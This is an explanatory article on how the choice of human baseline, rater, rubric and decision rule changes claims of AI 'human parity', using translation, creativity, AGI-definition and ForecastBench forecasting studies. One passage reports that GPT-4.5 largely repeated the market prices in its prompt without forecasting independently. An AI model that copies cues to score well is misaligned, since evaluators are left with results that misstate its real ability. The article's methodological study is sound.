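# How the choice of human comparison shapes claims that AI is human-level

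## What it means to say that AI output is human-level

Researchers, companies and journalists call an artificial intelligence (AI) system "human-level" when its work is about as good as people's. They have applied the term to systems that play Go, label photographs, transcribe telephone conversations, translate news, write fiction and forecast events. The narrower term "human parity" is the claim that AI output is as good as human output on a stated task, by a stated measure and decision rule.

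A claim that AI output is human-level always compares the AI with particular people, but not always with the same sort of people. When IBM's chess computer Deep Blue played Garry Kasparov, the standard was clear because he was the world champion. Research on language has mostly used people with less exceptional skill. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) traced the sources of the "human baselines" on popular tests of language understanding. On six of the ten tasks in SuperGLUE, a well-known suite of such tests, the human score came from crowd workers (people recruited online and paid per task) who answered a sample of 100 questions.

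A claim that AI output is human-level rests on five choices. The first two are the comparison group, meaning the people whose work the AI is measured against, and the conditions they work in, which affect the quality of their work. The other three are the raters who score the results, the material and rubric (the written criteria and scale) they use, and the decision rule that turns the scores into a verdict.

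### The 2018 definition

Hassan, Aue and colleagues at Microsoft (2018) gave the first influential formal statement of human parity in *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation*, which offers two definitions. Under the first, intuitive definition, a machine has reached parity if a bilingual person judges its translation to be equivalent in quality to a human one. Under the second, statistical definition, which they used, a machine has reached parity if the quality scores of its translations of a test set do not differ significantly from those of the corresponding human translations. They counted a difference as significant if a gap at least that large would occur by chance no more than one time in twenty if the two sources were equal in quality. By this definition, their system reached parity with translations that Microsoft had ordered from a professional vendor.

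Hassan and colleagues hedged this more than the title suggests. Parity in their sense does not mean that the machine is better than the translators, or that its output is free of errors. It also holds only against one particular set of human translations, and need not carry over to other subjects or language pairs. Their own results illustrate the point about particular translations: the system that tied with the vendor's work scored significantly higher than a different human translation, the one the organizers of the test had supplied. (The rule has a separate weakness, which is that failing to detect a difference is not the same as showing there is none.)

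### Ten writers and a model

An invented example shows how much the choice of human comparison matters. Ten writers each produce a short story from the same prompt, and raters score the stories from 1 to 10. The writers' stories get 4, 5, 5, 6, 6, 6, 7, 7, 8 and 9, and a model's story gets 6.5.

The writers' mean score is 6.3, so the model is above average, and it beats six of the ten writers. But it falls well short of both the top three writers' mean of 8 and the best writer's score of 9. Two newspapers could report these scores correctly and still disagree about whether AI now writes at human level.

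The verdict also depends on which writers took part and how much time they had. Without the three best writers, the mean would have been about 5.6 and the model would have beaten six of the remaining seven. Against only the best four, it would have beaten nobody. If all ten had been given an extra day for revision and each had gained half a point, their mean would have risen to 6.8 and the same model would have been below average.

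### Four basic measures

The mean rating is the sum of the scores divided by their number, here 63 divided by 10. Some raters mark more harshly than others, so researchers often rescale each rater's scores before averaging, as Hassan and colleagues did. Suppose one rater's scores average 40 and another's average 70, both with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 10. After rescaling, a 50 from the first rater counts the same as an 80 from the second, because each is one standard deviation above that rater's average.

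A win rate is the share of paired comparisons that one source's output wins. If we pair the model's story with each writer's in turn and let the higher score win, the model wins six of ten comparisons, a win rate of 60%, where 50% would be level. The win rate doesn't measure the margin. Läubli, Castilho and colleagues (2020) point out in *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation* that rankings in general show that one system is better than another but not by how much. Because it ignores margins, a win rate can disagree with a comparison of mean scores. Against three writers who scored 6, 6 and 9, the model's 6.5 wins two of three comparisons but is below the writers' mean of 7.

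Inter-rater agreement is about the raters, not the stories. The usual statistic is Cohen's kappa, which Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018), in *Attaining the Unattainable?*, write as

$$\kappa = \frac{P(A) - P(E)}{1 - P(E)}$$

where P(A) is the proportion of cases on which the raters agree and P(E) the proportion on which they would agree by chance. Say two raters mark 100 stories as publishable or not and agree on 70 of them. If chance alone would give agreement on 50, kappa is (0.7 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 0.4. Zero is chance and 1 is complete agreement. (Krippendorff's alpha, which some studies report instead, is read in much the same way.) A low value is ambiguous, since it can come from careless raters or a vague rubric, but also from honest differences of taste.

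A confidence interval shows how far a result might be off because the sample is small. The ten writers are a sample of all the writers the organizer might have recruited, and the 95% confidence interval for that larger group's mean runs from about 5.2 to 7.4. (If one repeated the study many times, about 95% of the intervals built this way would contain the true mean.) The model's 6.5 lies inside the interval, so a sample of ten is too small to show whether the model is above or below the average for writers of this kind. With a thousand writers and the same spread of scores, the interval would shrink to roughly 6.2 to 6.4, and 6.5 would be above it. Neither interval accounts for the uncertainty in the model's own score, which comes from a single story.

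### The five choices in published studies

Published comparison groups range from the general public to specialists. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind proposal, recommends a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. It treats scores below the sample's median, above the median and at the 99th percentile as three different findings. The benchmark *TasteVal* (2026), which tests judgement about which experiments to run, used 24 people with research experience directly related to their tasks and took the best human attempt on each task as the standard. According to *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed et al., 2026), AI researchers tend instead to use whoever is easy to recruit, such as graduate students, collaborators or crowd workers.

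Working conditions vary just as widely. *TasteVal* paid each expert to spend 4 to 16 hours reading up on the field beforehand, and barred AI help with designing experiments or interpreting their results. In *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests whether AI can build working AI agents, two people attempted each task with a soft limit of four hours. They could use an AI coding assistant that ran on Claude Opus 4.8, the same model that built the agents they were compared with. The model's agents did worse than the stronger human attempt on most tasks, but because the people could use the model too, this doesn't show how an unaided person would have done. Declerck and colleagues found that hourly pay ranged from $3.60 to $23.75 across the SuperGLUE tasks, and they suspect that low pay helps explain why machines beat people so clearly on the lowest-paid task.

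The best evidence on raters and rubrics is a survey of what researchers disclose. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 284 papers from computational linguistics conferences in which people evaluated longer machine-written texts. Among papers that reported the number of raters, the median was three. Of all the papers, 29% gave no demographic information about the raters. Among the rest, half used people they described as domain experts, 31% used students, and 13% used the paper's own authors, who may not have been impartial.

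Nearly all the papers (98%) named the qualities that raters scored, but only about half included the raters' guidelines or any justification for choosing those qualities. The format varied too: 26% of the papers used yes-or-no judgements, 22% paired comparisons, 22% Likert scales (graded options, typically from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree") and 21% numeric scales. Results from different questions or formats are not interchangeable. Microsoft's raters, for instance, judged only how accurately the translation conveyed the meaning of the source, so a stiff but faithful sentence could score near the top. Raters asked about style might have ranked the same sentences differently.

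Readers are least likely to notice the choice of decision rule. "No significant difference", "a win rate of at least 50%", "above the median person" and "as good as the best person" are all defensible rules, but the ten writers show that they can lead to different conclusions. Mei and colleagues found that only 9% of the papers reported statistical metrics, and that none had used a power analysis, which calculates how large a sample must be to detect a difference of a given size. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities in AI models, requires stricter reporting. Developers must state how many people formed the human baseline, what qualifications and resources those people had, and how the developers recruited them. If the human figure is neither a mean nor the same statistic as the model's, the developers must also say why they chose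 it.

### Who does what in a study

People can have three roles in a single study, and the phrase "compared with humans" does not distinguish between them. Some write the work that the AI's output is compared with, some do the rating, and some supply the answer key. In the Microsoft study, professional translators wrote the human translations, bilingual crowd workers did the rating, and there was no answer key. A multiple-choice benchmark has an answer key but usually no raters, because a program marks the answers.

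Sometimes the same group of people provides both the human attempts and the answer key. For SQuAD1.1, a reading test, the researchers collected at least three workers' answers to each question, treated one answer as the "human" attempt and used the rest as the key. The human score therefore measures how often workers chose the same words, and Declerck and colleagues think it probably understates how well people can do.

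Even when the roles are separate, the answer key may not reflect what people think. In *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) tested 300 items from ten benchmark tasks, mostly about social and common-sense reasoning, on 240 new participants. On average, 63.5% of participants agreed with the official label, and on 26.7% of the items fewer than half did. On those items, a model can score above the typical person by giving an answer that most people reject. A language model can also act as the rater, and about half of the papers that Mei and colleagues read used such an "LLM judge".

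"The crowd" is also ambiguous, because it can mean a single crowd worker or a pooled crowd, in which many people's answers are combined into one. Suppose five workers each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. Their majority vote is right about 94% of the time, so a model that scores 88% is better than any one of them but worse than the five together. Real mistakes tend to overlap, so pooling usually helps less than this. Benchmarks use both kinds of baseline. The human score was a majority vote on most SuperGLUE tasks but an average of individual scores on one of them, and SQuAD1.1 used one worker's answer at a time. In forecasting, "human crowd" normally means the pooled kind, as it does in the review *AI forecasting in 2026*.

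### Why forecasters have to specify the human

A prediction of "human-level AI" by some date can be checked only if it specifies which human is meant. Public claims often don't. In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang said that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad rather than only specialized abilities, had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said much the same. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither gave a definition, a test or a threshold. According to Musser's *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, AI had met some older definitions of AGI years earlier but still lacked abilities essential to others.

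Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, specifies the human comparison for two levels of AGI. "Minimal AGI" can do the cognitive tasks that most people typically perform, while "full AGI" covers the whole range of human cognition, including developing new scientific theories and composing symphonies. He expects full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*.

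A similar gap appears on the forecasting platform Metaculus. In July 2026, its median forecast was September 2027 for the first "weakly general" AI and November 2030 for the first "general" AI. The weaker version requires tasks that a typical college-educated person could easily complete, while the stronger version, whose criteria the Longterm Wiki reproduces, requires tasks that "at least some humans" could complete. The different human comparison doesn't account for all of the three-year gap, because the stronger question also adds new tasks, including robotics.

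## Average person, expert or best performer

People's skill at most tasks varies widely, so "human-level" can mean almost any point in that range, as the two Metaculus questions illustrate. If scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), the gap between two such points is easy to calculate.

### The arithmetic of the bell curve

Suppose human scores are normally distributed and a model scores 0.5 standard deviations above the human mean. It beats 69% of people, so its developer could fairly call it better than most people. But it does worse than the average member of the top half, who scores 0.80 standard deviations above the overall mean, and far worse than the average member of the top tenth, who scores 1.75 above it.

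Those two averages come from a standard formula. If z is the score that only a fraction p of people exceed, the mean score of those people is

$$\frac{\varphi(z)}{p}$$

where φ(z) is the height of the bell curve at z. For the top half, z is 0 and the height is 0.399, and 0.399 / 0.5 gives 0.80.

| Bar | Standard deviations above the mean | Share of people below it |
|---|---|---|
| Average person | 0 | 50% |
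| *The model in the example* | *0.50* | *69%* |
| Mean of the top half | 0.80 | 79% |
| Mean of the top quarter | 1.27 | 90% |
| Expected best of 10 people | 1.54 | 94% |
| Mean of the top tenth | 1.75 | 96% |
| 99th percentile | 2.33 | 99% |
| Expected best of 100 people | 2.51 | 99.4% |

A model has to beat 79% of people to match the mean score of the top half, because the best performers raise that mean well above the overall median.

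The best human score is an especially unstable standard because it tends to rise with the number of people tested. If scores are normally distributed, the expected best score among ten people is 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, while among a thousand people from the same population it is 3.24. A model could therefore beat the best person in a small study and lose to the best person in a large one with the same score.

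Luck also inflates the human benchmark when researchers choose the top performers by the same scores they compare with the model's, because some of those people had a good day. If scores were normally distributed and correlated at 0.7 across two sittings of a test, the top tenth from the first sitting would average about 1.75 standard deviations above the mean on that sitting, but only about 1.23 (0.7 × 1.75) on the second. A model's score is usually an average over many attempts, so luck affects it much less.

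### A creativity test with 100,000 participants

In the largest comparison of human and machine creativity to date, Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues compared language models with 100,000 people on the Divergent Association Task, which involves naming ten nouns that are as different from each other as possible (*Divergent creativity in humans and large language models*, *Scientific Reports*, January 2026). According to the University of Toronto's *AI more creative than most*, a highly creative person might choose words like "galaxy", "velvet" and "hurricane", while a person of average creativity might choose "cat", "dog" and "hamster".

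A program scores the answers. It represents each word as a long list of numbers, based on which words tend to appear near it in a large body of text, and measures the average distance between the first seven valid words. Most scores fall between 50 and 100.

The sample was split equally between men and women and across five age groups. About 80% of the participants lived in the United States and the rest in four other English-speaking countries. They heard about the study from news articles, social media or friends and took the test on its website. The "average person" in this comparison is therefore the average volunteer, and people who seek out a creativity test may well be better at it than the general public.

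Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues collected 500 responses from each model. GPT-4 scored significantly above the human mean, while Gemini Pro's score did not differ significantly from it. Raising GPT-4's temperature, which makes its word choice more random, increased its mean to 85.6, higher than 72% of the human scores. In a wider comparison of models released between January 2023 and June 2025, several beat the average person, but none reached the mean of the top half, and the gap was wider for the top quarter and wider still for the top tenth. This fits the bell curve, on which a score higher than 72% of the others is comfortably above average but below the mean of the top half, which is higher than 79%.

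The scores also don't measure variety across responses, because each response is scored separately. "Microscope" appeared in 70% of GPT-4's responses, and "ocean" in more than 90% of those from GPT-4-turbo, a later version. The most common human choice, "car", appeared in 1.4% of human responses. A model can therefore score as well as a typical person while producing far less variety than a group of people.

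The researchers then had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and a smaller model, Vicuna, write haikus, film synopses and very short stories, and automatically scored how widely the ideas in each text ranged. GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 on all three, but the human haikus and synopses scored higher than the models'. (There were no human short stories for comparison.) The human synopses came from a film database and the haikus from a poetry website, and the researchers suggest that these writers were probably more skilled than the volunteers who took the word test. GPT-4 had beaten the average volunteer on that test, but since both the task and the people changed, the study can't separate their effects on the results.

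Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues concluded that it was premature to fear that AI would soon replace creative professionals. That conclusion goes beyond their data. They had no information about the volunteers' occupations, and the top tenth of volunteers on a four-minute word game is not a sample of novelists or copywriters.

### Newer models on creativity tests

Newer models score higher than the ones in that study. Schapiro, Gladstone and colleagues (2026) gave the same task to 55 models in *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?*, and GPT-5.4 had the highest mean score, 91.7. Whether that score beats the top tenth of people depends on which sample of people it is compared with.

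Schapiro and colleagues took their human figures from an earlier study, in which the mean was 78.4 and the standard deviation 6.4. If those scores were normally distributed, the top tenth would average about 89.6, and GPT-5.4 would be above them. But Zhuo, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Language Models Show Diminishing Returns in Divergent Creativity*, pooled results from 26,585 people in 159 countries or regions and found a mean of 80.9 and a standard deviation of 6.6. By the same calculation their top tenth would average about 92.4, just above GPT-5.4. (They also scored all ten words rather than the first seven, so the two scales may not match exactly.)

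The instructions also affect scores. Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues told the models to avoid specialized vocabulary. The prompt that Schapiro and colleagues used had no such rule, and GPT-5.4 used "quasar" in 39 of 40 responses at one setting. GPT-4-turbo did notably worse than GPT-4 in the January study, but under the looser rules it scored 87.9, higher than GPT-4's best January result. So some of the apparent progress since then probably comes from the change in instructions.

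Earlier results on this task varied just as much. *Probing the "Creativity" of Large Language Models* (Chen and Ding, 2023) reported that GPT-4 outperformed 96% of people when it always chose the most likely next word. *The current state of artificial intelligence generative language models is more creative* (Hubert, Awa and Zabelina, 2024) compared GPT-4 with 151 people on this task and two others and found it more creative on all three.

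The word test may also reveal little about creativity in machines. Schapiro and colleagues wrote a simple program that picks each new word to be as distant as possible from the previous ones, and it averaged 94.1, above every model. Nakajima, Zuiderveld and Pezzelle (2026), in *Beyond Divergent Creativity*, found that no family of models beat nouns drawn at random from a dictionary, at least when distance was measured with a newer method. The test still has some value, since Schapiro and colleagues found that models with high scores also tend to do well on creative-writing benchmarks. But a percentile on it is weak evidence of where a model would rank among people in creativity generally.

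*PainterBench* (Dalumura Hettige and Oppenlaender, September 2026) gave 14 models a fragment of a shape and asked each to turn it into the most original drawing it could. Crowd workers rated the results alongside 300 human drawings from an existing research collection, without knowing that any of them came from machines. GPT-6 Astra's mean creativity rating was higher than the ratings of 299 of the 300 human drawings, and Claude Fable 5's was higher than those of 77% of them.

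The ranking depends on what raters are asked, though. When the same raters judged whether a drawing showed a recognizable object or scene, GPT-6 Astra beat 80% of the human drawings and Claude Fable 5 beat only 37%. GPT-6 Astra also drew a snail in 36 of its 150 drawings, and this kind of repetition doesn't lower ratings of single drawings. The human drawings were responses to a psychological test, so the study doesn't show how GPT-6 Astra compares with professional illustrators.

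In *Evaluation of Large Language Models as Tools, Models, and Partners*, Huang, Liu and Yang (2026) reviewed research up to June 2026 on tests of this kind, which ask for many different ideas. In most independent comparisons, the models beat the average person by roughly 0.5 to 2.6 standard deviations. On a bell curve, that range runs from the 69th percentile to above the 99th. In the review, the best people still led in large samples, but GPT-6 Astra's drawings suggest that this no longer holds on every test.

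### Which humans the definitions of AGI use

Researchers who propose ways to measure general intelligence also have to choose a point on the human range and the population that defines that range. Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind chose adults with at least an upper secondary education because real-world tasks require knowledge and abilities that people usually develop by adulthood and through schooling. They set their highest standard at the 99th percentile rather than the best person in the sample because the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify.

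Even their middle standard is harder to meet than the word "median" suggests, because a system has to beat the median on all ten mental faculties they list, including memory, reasoning and social cognition. If the ten were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on every one. Human abilities tend to be positively correlated, but even if every pair correlated at 0.5, only one person in eleven would be. An AI system that met this standard would have fewer weak spots than most people in the sample.

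Romero and colleagues propose the whole world's population as the reference. They assign each test question a difficulty level

$$L = -\log_B p$$

where p is the share of the world's people who would answer it correctly and B is a base that they estimate separately for each ability. With a base of 10, one person in ten can answer a question at level 1, and one in a hundred can answer a question at level 2. Say half of all graduate students can answer a certain question but only 5% of humanity can. Its level would be 0.3 if the students were the reference and 1.3 with the world as the reference, so a model that answers it looks far more impressive on the world scale.

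Nobody has tested a random sample of humanity, so Romero and colleagues start from the results of existing tests, such as the PISA tests for schoolchildren, and ask a language model to estimate how the rest of the world would do, given differences in age, schooling, health and language. They checked the method by using the results of smaller groups within a sample to predict the results of the whole sample. This check is reasonable, but it can't show that the estimates are right for populations that none of the tests covered.

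Other definitions compare AI with people who already have the relevant skill. *Levels of AGI* (Morris et al., Google DeepMind, 2023) calls a system "competent" if it matches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, "expert" at the 90th and "virtuoso" at the 99th. Counting only skilled adults raises the standard considerably. If one adult in a hundred can translate from Chinese to English, the median translator is better at it than 99.5% of adults. Shane Legg's "minimal AGI", by contrast, needn't translate Chinese at all, since most people can't.

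Surveys of AI researchers also differ in which humans they use for comparison. In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom asked when machines would be able to carry out most human professions at least as well as "a typical human". Read literally, this is a very low bar for surgery, which a typical human can't perform, though respondents may have pictured a typical surgeon. In later surveys, Grace and colleagues asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than "human workers". That wording suggests a comparison with the people who do the work, and it adds a cost condition. A difference between the forecast dates in the two sets of surveys could therefore reflect the questions as much as any change in what researchers expect.

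### How the comparison group moves the date

Putting several human groups and many AI models on one scale makes it possible to estimate how much the choice of comparison group matters. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* attempts this by building on the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general measure of AI ability from the research group Epoch AI. The method uses scores on dozens of benchmarks to estimate each benchmark's difficulty and each model's capability, so researchers can compare two models that never took the same test. The lab added groups of people to the data as if they were models, using human scores from published studies. It then fitted a straight line to the capabilities of the three best models at each date and noted where the line crossed each human group's estimated capability.

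| Comparison group | Whom it covers | Capability score | When the line crosses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average human | Crowd workers and other non-specialists | 0.55 | December 2022 |
| Skilled generalist | Educated people outside their own field | 1.54 | February 2024 |
| Domain expert | Specialists with or near a PhD, or expert professionals | 2.54 | May 2025 |
| Committee of domain experts | Experts' pooled or averaged results | 2.97 | No date given |
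| Top performer | Elite individuals, such as olympiad medalists | 4.53 | October 2027 (projected) |

By this estimate, AI reached human level in 2022, 2024 or 2025, or has not yet reached it, depending on which humans it is compared with. The strongest model in the data was GPT-5, at 2.81, so the date for top performers is a projection from models that are now more than a year old.

A simple rule connects the scores to the dates. If the best models improve by a steady r points a year, then

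$$T_B - T_A = \frac{C_B - C_A}{r}$$

where C_A and C_B are the scores of two human groups and T_A and T_B are the dates when AI reaches them. In words, the shift in the date equals the gap between the groups divided by the yearly rate of improvement. The lab's dates imply a rate of about 0.82 points a year. Domain experts score 1.00 points above skilled generalists, so a switch from generalists to experts delays the date by about 1.2 years. A switch from average people to top performers delays it by 3.98 / 0.82, or nearly five years. The rule also supplies a rough date for the expert committees, which are 0.43 points above individual experts: about half a year later, or around November 2025.

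The choice of human comparison therefore matters most where people differ greatly and AI improves slowly. If AI improved twice as fast, the time between matching the average person and matching the top performer would fall to about two and a half years. The same calculation works on other scales if progress is steady. If models gained half a standard deviation a year on some task, they would pass the mean of the top tenth of people three and a half years after passing the average person.

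The dates are much less reliable than the rule. As the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab points out, most groups have only two to four scores, from studies with very different sample sizes, time limits and incentives. The top-performer score is based on two results of 90%, one from the best player of a geography game and the other from a three-time gold medalist at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The 95% confidence interval for the crossing, May 2027 to March 2028, does not include the uncertainty in that score. An error of half a point in the score would move the date by about seven months.

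The committee score is even less reliable. Part of it comes from a mathematics benchmark on which about 40 people, working in teams, together solved 35% of the problems. The other part is the rate at which finance experts agreed with one another, which isn't a score on the task.

The order of the groups also depends on which benchmarks the lab kept. It removed 8 of the 38, mostly tests of common sense and visual puzzles, because their designers had made them easy for people and hard for AI. With those included, the average human ranked above the domain expert. Few experts had taken the common-sense tests and few ordinary people had taken the hard scientific ones, so ordinary people ranked higher for doing well where AI struggled. The lab's ranking therefore holds at best for technical and scientific questions. People and AI don't fit on a single scale for common sense, where an average person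 may outperform a model that beats experts at chemistry.

A reader objected that the claims couldn't be true because average people, generalists and experts all still have jobs. The lab replied that its results cover well-defined benchmark questions and don't show that a model could replace an expert at work, where tasks are longer and more ambiguous.

### The case for each baseline

The main argument for an average baseline is that average human work is often what people would get without the AI. Most people who want a complaint letter, a birthday poem or a guess about next year's inflation would otherwise produce it themselves. If a model is at the 69th percentile of the public, about 69% of people would get a better result from the model than from their own effort, and a comparison with professionals would not show that benefit. Average baselines are also easier to measure reliably, because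 there are many ordinary people to recruit and the mean of a large sample is stable.

The argument for an expert baseline is that people hire experts for skilled work, and on such tasks an average baseline can make a mediocre system look remarkable. A company that needs a contract translated hires a translator, so it isn't helped by knowing that a machine translates better than the average adult. For the same reason, forecasting studies compare AI with superforecasters (people selected for outstanding records of accurate forecasts), and some studies of fiction use professional writers.

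Experts are harder to recruit, however, and "expert" is a loose term. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's data include two groups of PhD-level specialists who took GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. One group scored 81% and the other 70%, so whether a model that scored 75% was above or below expert level would depend on which group it was compared with.

For claims about jobs, the right baseline is still an expert, usually the median practitioner, since few employers can hire the best in the field. For claims about what AI offers the general public, the average person is a better baseline. The same result can matter differently to these two audiences. Jay Olson, who devised the word test and co-wrote the 100,000-person study, told the University of Toronto that language models might especially help less creative people, but he wondered whether highly creative people who used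 them would end up with less creative ideas.

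## One forecaster or the median of many

Whether the comparison group is experts or ordinary people, a study can compare the AI with each person individually or with the group's combined forecast. Forecasting studies usually combine people's probabilities by taking the median, which makes the human side much harder to beat. "The superforecaster median" is the combined forecast of a whole group, though it can sound like the forecast of one superforecaster of middling ability.

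Suppose three people forecast three events, all of which happen. Each person gives 80% to two of the events and 20% to the third, and a different event gets the 20% from each person. Each person's Brier score (the mean squared difference between probabilities and outcomes, where lower is better) is 0.24. But two of the three people gave 80% to every event, so the median forecast is always 80% and its Brier score is 0.04.

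### Why a pool beats its members

How much pooling helps depends on the correlation between the forecasters' errors. Suppose n equally good forecasters share a fixed bias b. Each one's error is b plus a part that varies from question to question, with an average of zero and a variance of σ². The correlation between any two forecasters' varying parts is ρ.

Averaging the forecasts does nothing to b, because everyone has it, but the varying parts partly cancel. The variance of their mean is the sum of n variances of σ² and n(n − 1) covariances of ρσ², all divided by n². Adding the squared bias gives the expected squared error of the averaged forecast:

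$$b^2 + \sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}\right)$$

If forecasters' errors have a variance of 0.04 (a typical error of 20 percentage points), a pairwise correlation of 0.5 and no shared bias, one forecaster's expected squared error is 0.04. The average of 39 forecasters, the number of superforecasters in the best-known comparison with AI, has an expected squared error of 0.0205, about half as much.

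| Correlation of errors | One person | Average of 5 | Average of 39 | Unlimited crowd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0400 | 0.0080 | 0.0010 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.0400 | 0.0240 | 0.0205 | 0.0200 |
| 0.9 | 0.0400 | 0.0368 | 0.0361 | 0.0360 |

With a correlation of 0.5, five people already get four-fifths of the benefit of an unlimited crowd. With a correlation of 0.9, even an unlimited crowd improves on one person by only a tenth. (The formula is for the mean. If the errors follow a bell curve, the median of 39 forecasts does almost as well, at about 0.0208, and one wild answer affects it less.)

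These errors measure distance from an event's real probability, so they make up only part of a Brier score. If an event has a 70% chance, even a perfect forecaster, who says exactly 70%, will average 0.21 because the outcome is uncertain. In the example, one forecaster would average 0.25 and the pool of 39 about 0.23. That difference of 0.02 is as large as the gap between superforecasters and the best language model on a major benchmark in autumn 2025. With figures like these, a model that trailed the pooled superforecasters by 0.02 would have been about level with a single superforecaster.

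Real crowds show the same effect. Metaculus publishes a "community prediction", a median of all its users' forecasts that gives more weight to recent ones. The site reports that this median has ranked among its top ten forecasters in every two-year period since 2016. Shared bias is harder to remove, because adding forecasters with the same bias does not help. An analysis of about a million resolved questions found that collective forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas, according to EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026).

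### How ForecastBench compares people with models

The best-known comparison is ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs. Every two weeks it gives participants 500 yes-or-no questions about the future, so no model can have seen the answers in training. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger explain in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that two types of question each count for half of the overall score.

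A program generates 250 "dataset questions" from public data on armed conflict, economics and share prices, and from Wikipedia. One from September 2025 was whether Summer McIntosh would still hold the world record in the 400-metre individual medley a month later. The other 250 are "market questions", such as whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030, and come from the platforms Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative.

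ForecastBench's two human baselines are the median forecast of non-experts, whom the institute calls the "educated public", and the median forecast of superforecasters. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the benchmark's published data, reports that 39 superforecasters took part and forecast only once, on 21 July 2024. By August 2026, 57 of their 90 market questions had resolved. Those 57 count as much in their overall score as 521 resolved dataset questions.

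AI systems have kept answering new questions since then, and a later set may be easier or harder than the one the superforecasters faced. The institute therefore adjusts each Brier score for the difficulty of the question. On market questions, it uses the squared error of the market price as the measure of difficulty, so forecasters get credit for coming closer to the outcome than the market did. Dataset questions have no market price, so the institute estimates their difficulty with a two-way fixed-effects model:

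$$\text{Brier}_{ij} = a_i + d_j + e_{ij}$$

Here a is how badly forecaster i does in general, d is how hard question j is, and e is whatever a and d don't explain. Forecasters who answered questions in more than one round link the rounds. Suppose model A did 0.05 worse than the superforecasters on the July 2024 questions, and model B later did 0.04 better than A on a new set. The method would put B 0.01 behind the superforecasters, although B answered none of the July 2024 questions.

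This was GPT-4.5's position in 2025. It had no questions in common with the superforecasters, so, as Bastani and colleagues acknowledge, the comparison relied entirely on the models in between. Each intermediate comparison adds uncertainty. The method also assumes that model A forecasts as well in the later round as in the earlier one, which becomes doubtful as its knowledge goes out of date. The institute drops models from the difficulty estimates once they are more than a year past the end of their training data. In the institute's simulations, the adjusted scores had a rank correlation of 0.91 with forecasters' true skill, against 0.64 for ordinary Brier scores. The adjustment is clearly better than none, but a simulation can't measure how much error has built up over two years of real questions.

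### Passing the public, then drawing level with superforecasters

In autumn 2024, the public median ranked second on ForecastBench, behind the superforecasters and ahead of every language model. A year later it had fallen to 22nd. Because the median pools many people's forecasts, models had presumably passed the typical member of that crowd earlier.

The superforecaster median was still first in autumn 2025, with an adjusted Brier score of 0.081. GPT-4.5 was the best model, at 0.101, and the older GPT-4 scored 0.131. (Always answering 50% would score 0.25.) The statistician Nate Silver had recently predicted that AI would take 10 to 15 years to match top human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected one or two. Bastani and colleagues agreed with Cowen. The best models were improving by about 0.016 a year, and if that linear trend continued, they would match the superforecaster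 median in November 2026, with a 95% confidence interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

The same method gave June 2026 for dataset questions and March 2026 for market questions. The overall date is later than both because the overall ranking requires one model to do well on both types, and different models led on each. OpenAI's o3 was best on dataset questions and GPT-4.5 on market questions. The market date was suspect because GPT-4.5 had largely repeated the prices in its prompt. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices and matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions.

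In July 2026 the institute announced that AI had probably caught up. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, several systems were now statistically indistinguishable from the superforecaster median. For the top system, from the company Cassi AI, a test of the hypothesis that it was exactly as accurate as the superforecasters gave a one-sided p-value of 0.41. The figures were 0.16 and 0.15 for two submissions from xAI and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. (As with Microsoft's translations, the lack of a significant difference doesn't establish equality.)

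Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, as did an anonymous entry. On a preliminary leaderboard that counts only dataset questions, 17 submissions ranked above the superforecasters. The institute considered the market result more significant, because dataset questions reward looking up large amounts of data and calculating how often similar things have happened, which suits language models.

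The announcement included several caveats. The institute had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, and the statistical method it used to compare them with newer forecasts was becoming less reliable. The rankings could shift as more questions resolved. Many of the confidence intervals overlapped substantially, which was more consistent with parity than with an AI lead.

Parity in July 2026 was earlier than the November estimate but well inside its interval. This only roughly confirms the trend, because the entrants had changed. The 2025 estimate was based on language models with simple prompts and no access to news, while the systems that reached parity in 2026 could use search, extra training and other tools. Cassi's system, like the human median, combines many forecasts. It breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, collects forecasts from an ensemble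 of models and has another model analyse their reasoning before it gives a final probability.

### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions to governments, charities and businesses, replied eight days later with *Not So Fast*. The company has a commercial interest in the outcome, but several of its objections also appear in the institute's own caveats. Its main objection is that ForecastBench compares continually improving AI systems with a single snapshot of people from July 2024.

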